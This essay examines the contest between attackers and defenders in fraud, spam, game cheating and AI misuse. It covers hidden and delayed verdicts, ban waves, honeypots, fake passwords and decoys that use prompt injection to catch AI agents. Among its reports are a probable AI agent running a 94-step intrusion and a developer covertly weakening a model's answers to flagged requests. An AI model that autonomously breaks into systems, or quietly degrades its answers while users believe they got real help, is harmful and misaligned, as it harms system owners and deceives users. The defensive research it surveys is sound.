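One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

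A · (N − D) / N.

In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. The attacker gains at first because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but that advantage shrinks as the defender finds most of the flaws the attacker has found.

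The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if they use similar AI tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result helps only organisations that invest in defence. If attackers search harder and the defender does not, the attackers find more flaws.

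It is less clear whether defenders can ever fix every flaw in misuse detection, because a jailbreak can use any wording in any language and new features create new opportunities for attack. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set if each remaining attack has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If the set keeps growing, the defender can eventually block any particular attack but may never have all of them blocked at once.

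The defender can block all the attacks much sooner if each repair stops a whole family of them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and the defender discovers one at random in each round, sometimes finding the same one again. If each repair stops only that attack, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. A defender who learns slowly but makes broad repairs could therefore finish before one who gets instant labels but blocks one wording at a time.

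For jailbreaks, the condition most likely to fail is that the developer can discover every remaining attack, because a developer may never learn of a method its monitor misses.

### What has happened to fraud and spam?

Card thieves took a slightly smaller share of card spending in 2024 than in 2023. If faster feedback gave them a steadily growing advantage, that share would be rising. Losses fell from 6.6 cents per $100 to 6.4 cents, according to *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that covers the card industry worldwide. Total losses in 2024 were $33.41 billion, 1.2% less than the year before, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026).

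In Australia, the fraud rate fell from 77.6 to 71.8 cents per $1,000 in the 2025 financial year, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. The figures cover short periods and count only fraud that someone recognised and recorded. They also leave out what defenders spend on prevention and the sales that shops lose when they refuse honest customers. The decline shows that thieves are not taking a growing share of payments, but it doesn't show that defenders can stop them cheaply.

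The British figures are more mixed. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, reports that online purchases with stolen card details cost £423.5 million in 2025, 3% more than in 2024. Cases rose 13% to 3.2 million, so the average loss per case fell about 9% to roughly £130. Banks may have been stopping thieves sooner, or thieves may have chosen smaller purchases to avoid notice.

UK Finance also says that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments that the account's owner did not approve. Thieves stole £703.4 million, 5% less than the year before. On these figures, banks stopped about 70% of attempted fraud by value. But the amount prevented is harder to check than the amount lost, because blocked payments rarely get a reliable label.

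Some criminals may have moved to fraud that is harder for banks to block. Losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose by 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). A detector that looks for an unfamiliar device or location may miss these scams because the real customer is making the payment. Total fraud losses rose by 4%. Good results against one method can therefore hide an increase in another, though these figures don't show whether the same criminals switched.

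Spam is harder to judge from public numbers. Google's figure of nearly 10 million blocked messages a minute shows that spammers are still very active, but not how many messages get through or whether the senders make money. Still, email has remained usable through decades of spammers testing filters and changing their messages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever gets faster verdicts must eventually win.

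### When the argument works best

The argument is most convincing when an attacker needs only one success. A spammer must deliver thousands of messages to make money, so a provider that stops the campaign halfway prevents much of the harm. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. Banning the account an hour later comes too late to prevent that, and the profit model doesn't apply because the attacker has no reason to continue.

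Sharing also helps attackers. In the profit model, an attacker who pays $3,000 for a method that works for two hours and is then blocked for four loses money. If ten attackers split the cost and each still earns $1,000 an hour while the method works, each averages about $283 an hour over the full six hours. Hoffman points out that attackers learn from one another's successes and failures, and that an input that deceives one model will often deceive others trained for the same task. But a shared method is easier for defenders to find, because they can read the same forums and heavier use produces more traffic to detect.

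Defenders are in the weakest position when no victim complains. They can still see all the traffic, but they lack the user feedback that Stein and colleagues relied on, so they may not know which traffic is misuse.

Jailbreaks for dangerous technical help can meet all three conditions, but they fit the first premise poorly because the user may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct. Malicious code fits the whole argument better. It is quick to test, one working program may be enough for many attacks, and other criminals can copy it. Victims may complain to the police or their bank, but they will seldom know that an AI model helped, so the model's developer may never hear from them.

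## What happens when defenders hide or delay their verdicts?

Attackers get fast feedback largely because defenders provide it. Defenders can instead hide the verdict, blur it, falsify it or postpone it.

| Method | What the attacker sees | When the harm stops |
|---|---|---|
| Silent block: the defender stops the attempt without telling the sender | Apparent success | At once |
| Vague refusal: the defender reports a failure but not its cause | A failure with several possible causes | At once |
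| Random verdict: the defender deliberately gives some wrong verdicts | A verdict that may be false | At once, except where a false "allow" lets misuse through |
| Misleading answer: the defender returns something worth less than it seems | Apparent success | At once, if the answer is poor enough |
| Delayed enforcement: the defender detects misuse now and acts later | Real success, then a ban | When the ban comes |

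Only silent blocks and misleading answers can stop the harm while the attacker still believes that the attempt worked.

### Silent blocks

Facebook uses a silent block against suspected phishing messages, hiding them from everyone except their sender. This works because the sender can't see the recipient's screen. A card thief, by contrast, will notice if the goods never arrive.

The phisher will also notice eventually, because the lack of passwords reveals the verdict. Suppose 2% of recipients normally enter their passwords. If 150 messages in a row produce none, the attacker can be fairly sure something is wrong, since bad luck alone would cause this only about 5% of the time. A large campaign sends 150 messages within minutes, so the deception lasts about as long as people take to read and respond.

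An attacker can find out faster by sending a message to a test account and checking whether it arrives. Stein and colleagues recommend subverting such checks but do not explain how. One option would be to deliver the message to suspected test accounts and hide it from everyone else. If Facebook fails to recognise a test account, the attacker discovers the block, and if it mistakes a real person's account for a test account, that person receives the phishing message.

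### Vague refusals

Explanations for declined card payments are usually vague. Banks often return a code that gives no specific reason, and Stripe tells shops to show customers a generic message when the real reason is suspected fraud or a stolen card.

In the earlier example, a thief tests 1,000 stolen cards and 520 are refused. If the thief were told the true reason for each refusal, they could pick out the 120 refused cards that work and try them elsewhere.

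A generic refusal message prevents this, but it works less well if the shop explains harmless refusals. If 300 of the 400 dead cards had expired and the shop said so, 220 generic refusals would remain, and 55% of the cards refused that way would work, up from 23%. To protect the detector, the shop has to give the same generic message to honest customers whose cards have expired, so they don't know what to fix.

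### Random verdicts

A truthful verdict carries at most one bit of information, so an attacker needs at least about 20 verdicts to identify one rule among a million. If the defender reverses 10% of verdicts at random, each carries at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

and the minimum rises from 20 verdicts to about 38.

This small gain comes with many errors. In the earlier example of a million payments, the detector wrongly blocked 999 legitimate ones. Reversing 10% of its verdicts would raise that number to about 100,000 and let through about 80 of the 800 frauds it had caught.

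Reversing some verdicts at random would especially help an attacker who needs only one success. If 0.1% of attempts normally pass, reversing one verdict in ten would let about 10% pass, so the attacker would need about ten attempts on average instead of 1,000.

The defender could avoid this by reversing only "allow" verdicts, but the shop would still refuse a tenth of its honest customers. Each verdict would then carry at most about 0.76 bits, so an attacker would need at least about 26 verdicts. Reversing 40% of all verdicts would raise that minimum to about 690, but it would make the detector nearly useless.

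If the defender reverses verdicts at random and chooses anew each time, attackers can also repeat an attempt to find the true verdict. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the majority of five tries is right more than 99% of the time. Giving identical attempts the same verdict prevents this, although the attacker may get a new random choice by changing a trivial detail.

A defender can instead vary the checks and keep the verdicts accurate. Riot Games, which makes the online games League of Legends and VALORANT, checks riskier players differently from others. It also uses what it calls "seemingly arbitrary bans" to hide its methods. When a cheat goes undetected on a test account, that is then weaker evidence that it will work for other people, and the company doesn't have to ban anyone it believes innocent.

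### Ban waves in online games

Game companies have written more openly than most about delayed enforcement. They face developers who sell cheats, which are programs that aim or dodge for the player. In a ban wave, a company bans many accounts at once, often well after detecting them, so cheat developers can learn little from the date about what gave each account away.

In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez, a data engineer on Riot's anti-cheat team, says Riot often detects a cheater immediately but delays the ban. If bans were instant, a cheat developer could change the cheat, open a new account, see whether Riot banned it, and repeat until the cheat went undetected. Chavez says the delay slows this process and keeps Riot's detection methods useful for longer.

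If a developer makes 16 changes to a cheat and one of them triggers detection, the developer can find it by testing half of the changes on a new account, waiting for the verdict, and repeating the process with the half that contains it. This takes four rounds, or four days if bans come after one day and 120 days if they come after 30.

The developer can avoid most of this wait by using several test accounts at once. Sixteen accounts with one change each would give the answer in 30 days, but four are enough. The developer gives each change a four-digit binary code, from 0000 to 1111, and assigns one digit position to each account. Each account then runs the eight changes that have a 1 in its assigned position. If Riot bans only the first and third accounts, the change with the code 1010 caused the bans.

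This shortcut assumes that a single change is responsible and that the defender bans every detected account on time. A variable delay would make the shortcut less reliable, because an account still active on day 30 might be banned on day 40.

Cheap accounts weaken delayed enforcement. In a 2019 review of cheating in League of Legends, Riot Games described a "seemingly endless supply of stolen accounts". Riot later removed 3.5 million bot accounts before their owners sold them, partly to make replacements scarcer, according to */dev*, a retrospective by mirageofpenguins, a member of its anti-cheat team.

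#### The price of waiting

Delaying a ban protects the detection method but leaves the cheater in the game. The table shows this trade-off for an invented case. The company takes 20 days to detect each new version of a cheat, the cheat's developer needs four rounds of tests to get around the detection, and players who use the cheat replace every banned account.

| Delay before a ban | How long each detection method lasts | New detection methods needed per year | Accounts each cheater loses per year |
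|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 15.2 | 61 |
| 10 days | 40 days | 6.1 | 24 |
| 30 days | 120 days | 2.6 | 10 |

A longer delay saves the company's engineers a lot of work, but it makes cheating cheaper because each cheater buys fewer accounts. Delay makes the most sense when new detection methods are hard to find. If accounts are expensive, frequent bans may deter more players. Parallel testing removes much of the benefit of delay. With four test accounts, the cheat developer gets around a detection method in 30 days instead of 120, and the company needs about seven new methods a year instead of 2.6.

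Riot delays its bans only briefly. In League of Legends, the average cheater used to play more than 45 games before being banned and now plays fewer than ten. mirageofpenguins says most of the remaining delay is deliberate. Since each match has two teams of five, a cheater who plays nine games can still spoil them for up to 45 opponents. Chavez acknowledges this harm, and when he wrote, Riot was working on a way to return the ranking points that VALORANT players lose to cheaters it later bans.

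Some companies limit the harm cheaters can do while bans are delayed. Rocket League (2026) introduced software that cancels a match as soon as it detects cheating, without changing anyone's rating, while continuing to ban bots in waves. Cancelling the match protects the other players, but it also lets the cheater learn almost immediately that they were detected.

The makers of Call of Duty leave some detected cheaters in the game to study them, and weaken them in the meantime. Call of Duty (2022) describes a shield that protects other players from a cheater's shots, and Call of Duty (2023) adds decoy characters that only flagged cheaters can detect. According to Windows Central's *Team RICOCHET releases progress update in the fight against cheaters*, cheat developers eventually learn to work around such measures, and the studio then has to withdraw them.

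### What AI developers tell users

A chatbot can't block a request without the sender noticing, because the sender is also the one waiting for the answer. To hide the verdict, the developer has to return an answer that is worse than it looks.

Anthropic tried hiding its verdicts in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. The company was worried about helping rival developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. When a classifier detected a request for such help, Fable still replied, but Anthropic's system covertly made the answer less useful, for example by modifying the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original policy quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

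AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours of the release, and Anthropic apologised the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. A wrongly flagged user who gets a covertly weakened answer may build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

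According to Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, visible safeguards take time to develop because users can probe them, so they must be robust. The company said hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly, allowing it to release the model sooner with very few false positives. Goldman reports that Anthropic expected more false positives while it refined the visible version. Anthropic published no measurements of the difference, but its reasoning fits the theory of evasion, in which attackers depend on seeing verdicts.

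Flagged requests to Fable normally go to a less capable Opus model, and users now see a notice and the name of the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity, unless they have set up a switch to another model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). For Opus 5, a newer model, Anthropic blocks outright any attempts to extract its internal reasoning, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

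These notices help attackers as well as honest users. Anthropic advises people to edit a flagged message before retrying, and an attacker searching for wording that passes would do the same. To make such searches more expensive, the company charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and attempts to copy a model, where the company's false-positive rates are lowest. At an invented price of one cent per refusal, 660,000 refusals would cost $6,600, which might stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

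OpenAI has responded to suspicious requests in several ways that users can see. Early in 2026, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), it sent suspicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Codex, to a less capable model and displayed a notice. For some later models, OpenAI instead pauses the answer for an extra check and tells the user about it. Then either the answer continues or the user sees a message that the content can't be shown.

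If an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on all of that account's requests, including harmless ones. The user then learns little about any particular request from the pause, but can still see the final result.

OpenAI also delays action against whole accounts, but it uses the delay differently from Riot. When an organisation repeatedly exceeded the risk threshold for GPT-5, OpenAI returned an error and sent a warning email. It cut off access if the requests continued past a deadline, usually seven days. Many of these organisations run apps for other people, so the warning gives them time to find the user responsible. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the suspicious user.

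Delayed bans can stop someone who depends on a model for months of hacking or fraud, but not a user who needed only one dangerous answer.

### Wrongly blocked users

Visible verdicts also produce labels, because successful appeals reveal some of the defender's false positives. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, about one for every 20 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. These reversals corrected errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden, but they don't show how many bans were wrong, because most banned users didn't appeal.

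A silent block removes user complaints as a source of labels. Someone whose messages never arrive may assume their friends are ignoring them, and a researcher who gets a weakened answer may blame the model. The defender hears fewer complaints and may conclude that the detector is very precise, when users didn't know they had been flagged.

Riot's false-positive rate depends on this kind of evidence. Riot reports that fewer than one in 10,000 League of Legends bans hit someone who hadn't cheated, and that these players got their accounts back in less than 72 hours on average. The figures include only bans that Riot reversed, so they leave out innocent players who gave up. Appeals can also mislead. Riot reverses about 4% of cheating bans in VALORANT because someone had stolen the account, but Chavez says real cheaters often claim their accounts were stolen too.

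A vague explanation makes a verdict hard to appeal. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, horiyuko157 complained about a warning that followed what they described as ordinary web-design work. The reply acknowledged the lack of detail and said only a manual review could confirm the cause. This is one user's account, and the warning may have been justified, but an honest user who received it would not know what to change. The law firm Fenwick notes that game studios often need to conceal how detection works, but that this makes players more likely to see bans as unfair.

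### Duties to explain and duties of secrecy

European law requires some companies to explain their verdicts and forbids others from revealing them. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which store what users post, to explain their verdicts. This requirement covers Facebook, for example, but not a bank that refuses a card payment.

Article 17 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a service to give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's content, withholds payments, or suspends an account. The act's preamble also mentions "shadow banning", or restricting a user's visibility without their knowledge. A service that silently hides an ordinary user's posts for breaking its rules would therefore normally break the law.

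Delayed enforcement is easier to reconcile with the act. A company must give its reasons no later than when a restriction takes effect, so it can detect an account in March, ban it in April and explain the ban then. If the company also hid the account's posts in March, it would have to explain that restriction in March.

Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This covers bulk advertising spam, whose senders would benefit most from an explanation because they can easily test thousands of variations. It doesn't cover coordinated attacks whose content isn't commercial, such as a bot network spreading political propaganda. The duty to explain also doesn't apply when the service has no electronic contact details for the user.

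Some AI services also fall under the act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers blocked web addresses as well as action against accounts. A chatbot's refusal less clearly counts as a restriction under Article 17, because it withholds the model's answer rather than something the user posted.

Money-laundering law takes the opposite approach. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) forbids banks and other regulated firms from telling customers that their transactions are being examined for money laundering or have been reported to the authorities. The regulation applies from July 2027, but an earlier EU directive already requires member states to impose a similar ban. A customer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence before investigators arrived.

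This secrecy can also mean letting a suspicious payment go ahead. Under European Union (2024) rules, a bank that has reported a payment and weighed the risks may carry it out unless the authorities tell it not to. This resembles delayed enforcement, except that investigators have the bank's report and can trace or freeze the money. An innocent customer may still face delays and never learn why.

One company could face both duties over the same person. If an online marketplace also runs a regulated payment service, it may have to explain why it suspended a seller's listings but hide that it reported the seller's payments.

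### How much should a defender reveal?

A statement of reasons can name the rule a user broke without listing the signals that exposed the violation. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models the choice of how much to reveal. In the model, the defender uses a fixed detector, and people have beliefs about which of several possible detectors it is. The defender can truthfully rule some of them out. People then decide whether to change how they appear to the detector, given the money or effort the change would take and their chance of passing.

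A detector can make fewer errors when the defender reveals it completely than when the defender hides it, because honest people also need to know what it looks for. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghalme and others on the "price of opacity", the detector's error rate when hidden minus its error rate when revealed. Revealing only part of the information can work better still.

For example, suppose an online marketplace accepts new sellers who provide the right one of four possible documents. Acceptance is worth $100 to any seller. Each document costs an honest seller $30 to obtain and a fraudster $60 to forge.

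- If the marketplace reveals nothing, one document has a 25% chance of being right, which is worth $25. Nobody applies, because even an honest seller would lose money on average.
- If it names the right document, everyone applies. Honest sellers gain $70 and fraudsters gain $40.
- If it says only that the right document is one of a particular two, an honest seller can provide both for $60 and gain $40. A fraudster would have to spend $120 to be sure of passing, or $60 for a 50% chance worth $50, so fraudsters stay away.

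The partial hint separates the two groups because only honest sellers can afford to satisfy both possible rules. Finding the best hint can be much harder in realistic cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, even if a single number describes how well qualified each person is. They give efficient solutions for cases where people consider all the remaining detectors equally likely.

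Secrecy can also put some honest people at a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Bechavod and others in which people learn about a hidden scoring rule from the results of others like themselves. Groups with access to fewer past results know less about what to change and can get worse scores. In the marketplace, a seller whose friends have already joined could ask them which document worked.

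The model gives each person one decision, but attackers in the four domains can usually try again. A fraudster who forges one of the two documents for $60 and submits it loses $10 on average, but learns from the verdict which document is right and then makes $40 on every later account. The hint keeps fraudsters out only if the marketplace can recognise repeat applicants or delay each verdict long enough to make testing unprofitable. Honest sellers would face the same delay.

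## Can honeypots and canaries give defenders fast, reliable labels?

Decoys can give defenders new labels, which hiding verdicts from attackers does not. A honeypot is a decoy system, account or address that legitimate users have no reason to touch. A canary is a single decoy item, such as a fake password or file. Defenders get a label as soon as someone touches a decoy, with almost no delay for verification. If someone logs in with a password that exists only as bait, for example, the defender knows something is wrong without a victim's complaint or a reviewer's judgment.

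### The arithmetic of a decoy

Decoys are most useful when misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, so a service with 10 million users has 100 attackers. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them but also flags about 100,000 legitimate users. If the service plants a decoy that 20% of attackers and one in 10 million legitimate users touch, the decoy flags 20 attackers and about one legitimate user. It misses the other 80 attackers, but nearly all of its positive labels are correct.

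| Detector | Attackers flagged, out of 100 | Legitimate users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| One decoy | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| One decoy that more legitimate users touch (1 in 100,000) | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Ten decoys like the one in the second row | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The third row shows that a decoy's labels are reliable only if legitimate users almost never touch it. Even one accidental touch per 100,000 people would make most of the labels wrong. The last row assumes that each attacker has an independent 20% chance of touching each decoy. That is optimistic, because an attacker who recognises one decoy will probably recognise others like it.

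Not touching a decoy is also only weak evidence that someone is legitimate. In this example, it lowers their chance of being an attacker only from 1 in 100,000 to 0.8 in 100,000, so the defender still needs another source of "legitimate" labels. But the defender can use the 20 confirmed attackers to train a classifier to look for the other 80.

### Spam traps and captured spam programs

A spam trap is an email address that belongs to no real person. Its owner may hide it in the code of a web page, where programs that collect addresses for spammers will find it but human visitors won't see it. Nobody asked for mail at that address, so a defender can label what arrives as spam without the doubts about a recipient's wishes that gray mail raises. A few of these labels will still be wrong. For example, a customer who mistypes their address when ordering could cause a shop's receipt to go to a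 trap.

Email honeypots and user complaints both feed blocklists of internet addresses that send spam, which mail servers check before accepting a message. Spammers once sent their mail through badly configured mail servers. Blocklists worked so well against these servers that spammers had to move to botnets, networks of thousands of hijacked computers. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes this history and proposes a different kind of decoy. The researchers ran captured spam programs on isolated computers. The spammer's control system sent these computers instructions as if they were part of the botnet, so the researchers could read new spam as the programs wrote it.

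The method relies on the fact that botnets generate their messages from templates written by spammers. Some of a template's text is fixed, some is random characters, and some is chosen from a list of phrases, such as ten possible subject lines. The researchers' system, Judo, compares messages from one captured program and finds the fragments that appear in all of them. It then determines whether the text between those fragments is random or comes from a list. The resulting pattern matches any message the template could produce, including ones not yet sent.

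In the most realistic test, Judo learned from one captured program, and the researchers tried its filters on spam from other copies in the same botnet. Depending on the botnet, Judo missed 0.07% to 0.99% of the spam when it built filters from 50 messages, and 0.92% to 3.56% when it used 500. Waiting for 500 messages raised the miss rate because more spam went out before the filter was ready, and the researchers counted all of it as missed. These filters matched none of about a million legitimate emails.

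Each program sent roughly 120 to 190 messages a minute, so collecting 50 took less than half a minute and collecting 500 took about three to four minutes. The calculation usually added less than ten seconds. Even this delay may be too long for the largest botnets. Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse, said that a one-minute delay would still allow "a very substantial spam campaign", according to Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010).

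A commercial filter at the researchers' university did much worse than the Judo filter on spam from one botnet, which advertised medicines in German and hid its links behind google.com. The commercial filter caught only 7.5% of it. But a Judo filter works only against botnets whose programs the defender has captured.

Pitsillidis and colleagues expected spammers to respond. Some spam programs already checked whether they were running on a simulated computer. Some botnets sent a new member a template only after it proved it could deliver mail to the outside world, which a fully isolated computer can't do. The researchers were more concerned that spammers might give every computer a slightly different template. A filter learned from one captured program would then fail on the rest, and customers would see little change in the messages.

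### Decoy websites

Defenders can also use decoys to measure the misuse their detectors miss. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for bots that inflate a website's visitor numbers. These bots are hard to label because they only have to load a page, as any reader would. An earlier study of 36 billion web requests used a commercial detector's verdicts as ground truth, so it couldn't identify the bots that fooled that detector.

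The researchers built a website that nobody had a reason to visit and bought traffic for it from 20 sellers who advertised their visits as realistic. Each seller received a link containing a different random string, so the researchers could tell which seller had sent each visit. The site recorded only requests that included one of those strings, because search engines' bots also visit newly registered websites and their harmless visits would otherwise have ended up in the data.

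Over three months in 2023, the site recorded 507,080 visits, and the researchers could treat all of them as bots. They had installed two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, with advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. DataDome missed 44.56% of the visits and BotD missed 52.93%. DataDome missed under 3% of one seller's visits and 97% of another's, and BotD missed every visit from three of the sellers.

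These figures don't directly contradict the advertised ones, because ordinary traffic includes many crude bots and real people that are easy to classify. They give a direct estimate of recall on bots built to avoid detection, which a company can't get from its own verdicts. The estimate applies only to traffic sold openly, and an operator with better bots may not sell to strangers.

The labels also helped improve detection. Bots disguise themselves by changing the details that a browser reveals, such as device type and screen size, and often produce combinations that no real device has. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote rules to find these combinations. The rules caught 48% of the visits DataDome missed and 45% of those BotD missed, but they also flagged about 3% of traffic from real users. A decoy's precision therefore doesn't carry over to a detector trained on its labels, because the detector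 has to classify users who never visited the decoy.

Newer bots use AI to read a page and decide what to do next. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built nine decoy sites with different defences and sent six of these web agents to them, along with older tools. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Modes advertised as hiding an agent often made it easier to detect. One did so because it sent traffic through internet addresses that the defences already treated as suspicious.

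Fayolle and colleagues also describe a decoy for crawlers, the bots that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a tool, AI Labyrinth, that sends suspected bots to AI-generated pages to waste their time and computing power. Visitors reach these pages only after Cloudflare's detector flags them, so their arrival is not independent evidence that they are bots. Their behavior there is better evidence, because a person sent by mistake would probably leave after a page or two, while a crawler might follow links through hundreds.

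### The Dota 2 ban

In 2023, the game company Valve used a canary to catch cheaters in its online game Dota 2. The cheats read information inside the game program that players aren't supposed to see, such as what their opponents are doing. Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released an update with a section of data that they would read but the game never reads during normal play. Valve told Game Developer that this gave it "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved".

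Dota 2 players had to install the update to join multiplayer games, so everyone who cheated online was exposed to the decoy. Valve then banned more than 40,000 accounts, according to Vumetric's *Valve “honeypot” used to ban 40,000 Dota 2 players using cheat* (2023). Banning them together kept the decoy secret while it collected evidence.

Valve could be so confident because only software reads the hidden data, so an honest player can't open it out of curiosity or by misclicking. A false positive would require a fault in the game itself or an innocent program that scans the game's memory. Valve published no count of wrongful bans, so its confidence is based on this reasoning and not on a measured error rate.

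Valve publicised the ban, which showed cheat developers exactly what to avoid. Valve had little to lose because it had already fixed the flaws that the cheats exploited. A defender whose decoy is still catching people has more reason to keep it secret.

### Fake passwords

Websites normally store each password as a hash, a scrambled form that can't easily be reversed. A thief who steals the password file can still recover many passwords by hashing likely guesses and looking for matches. Companies take six to eight months on average to discover a data breach, according to estimates cited by Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*.

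Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing fake passwords next to each real one. They recommended 20 passwords per account, 19 of them fake. A separate, well-protected computer stores only the position of the real password in each account's list. When someone logs in, the website sends this computer the position of the password they entered. If the position is wrong, the computer raises an alarm. The real user doesn't know the fakes exist, so anyone who enters one has probably seen a stolen copy of the password file.

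If the thief can't tell the fakes from the real password, each attempt to enter an account has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of entering two accounts without setting it off is 1 in 400. Even poor fakes would help against a thief who wants many accounts. Juels and Rivest consider the case in which each attempt has only a 25% chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who tries ten accounts would still set it off about 94% of the time.

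An older method is to create fake accounts, but a thief may recognise an invented user and leave that account alone. With fake passwords, defenders add them to real accounts, which the thief can't avoid without giving up the theft.

#### Why websites haven't adopted them

It is hard to invent fake passwords that a thief can't recognise. Huang and colleagues studied thieves who already know a user's passwords on other sites. This is realistic, since a 2020 report found more than 15 billion stolen logins in circulation. If a user's password on another site is "Rover2019", and the stolen list contains "Rover2020" and 19 unrelated passwords, the thief can easily pick the right one.

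The website could use similar fakes, such as "Rover2021" and "Rover2018". But someone who has learned the real password, perhaps through phishing, could guess a fake and set off the alarm even though nobody has broken into the website. If the site responded by making every user choose a new password, a prankster could cause a lot of trouble. Huang and colleagues tested existing ways of generating fakes for user-chosen passwords, and none had low rates of both missed thefts and false alarms.

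A thief may also be able to rule out fakes when the real password was made by a password manager, a program that generates and stores passwords. If all of the user's other passwords have 16 characters and no punctuation, the thief can discard any fake that doesn't fit. The website can try to imitate the user's settings, but it has seen only one of the user's passwords, while the thief may have seen several.

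If an attacker can touch a decoy on purpose to cause confusion, the false alarm rate depends on how easily they can find the decoy. The earlier arithmetic doesn't account for this, since it treated accidental touches as a fixed, tiny share of legitimate use. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that more than a decade after fake passwords were first proposed, no major login system had adopted them.

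### Decoys for AI agents

Anyone who breaks into a decoy server is attacking it, but the owner may also want to know whether the attacker is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to find out by setting up servers that seemed poorly protected and planting instructions for a language model in the messages an intruder would see, a technique called prompt injection. A simple script would ignore the instructions. A person could follow them but would need time to read and type, whereas the AI agents in the researchers' own tests typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

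In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and identified eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. At least one of the eight may have been a person, because its replies often took longer than ten seconds. The researchers caution that their servers received only a small share of the world's attacks and that they looked only for agents working on their own, so the count would not include people who used AI as an assistant.

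Decoys have since recorded much more capable visitors. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services described an intrusion into MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. One decoy posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools, and it offered a fake tool that seemed to hand out cloud passwords. The intruder picked that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions and tested the fake passwords within ten seconds. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a typing error.

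The decoy shows that this was an attack, because the owner would know about any security test it had authorised. It is less certain that the attacker was an AI. The evidence is its speed and accuracy, and Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, calls it only a probable AI.

Defenders are also getting these labels sooner because attackers search the internet faster. The median time for attacks on weaknesses in AI software to reach a new MadPot decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, when the fastest took 87 seconds, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. A new decoy can therefore reveal a new kind of attack on the day it goes online. Attackers find real servers with the same weakness just as quickly.

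#### Identifying the model

Planted instructions work less well as developers train models to ignore them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify an attacking model without such instructions. Its decoys offer something useful for the attack, such as a set of passwords, but require the agent to complete ordinary-looking steps first. One step might be to write a short explanation of a proposed change. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so the explanation is evidence of which model wrote it. Some decoys also request the model's name during the connection process, and agents often provide it.

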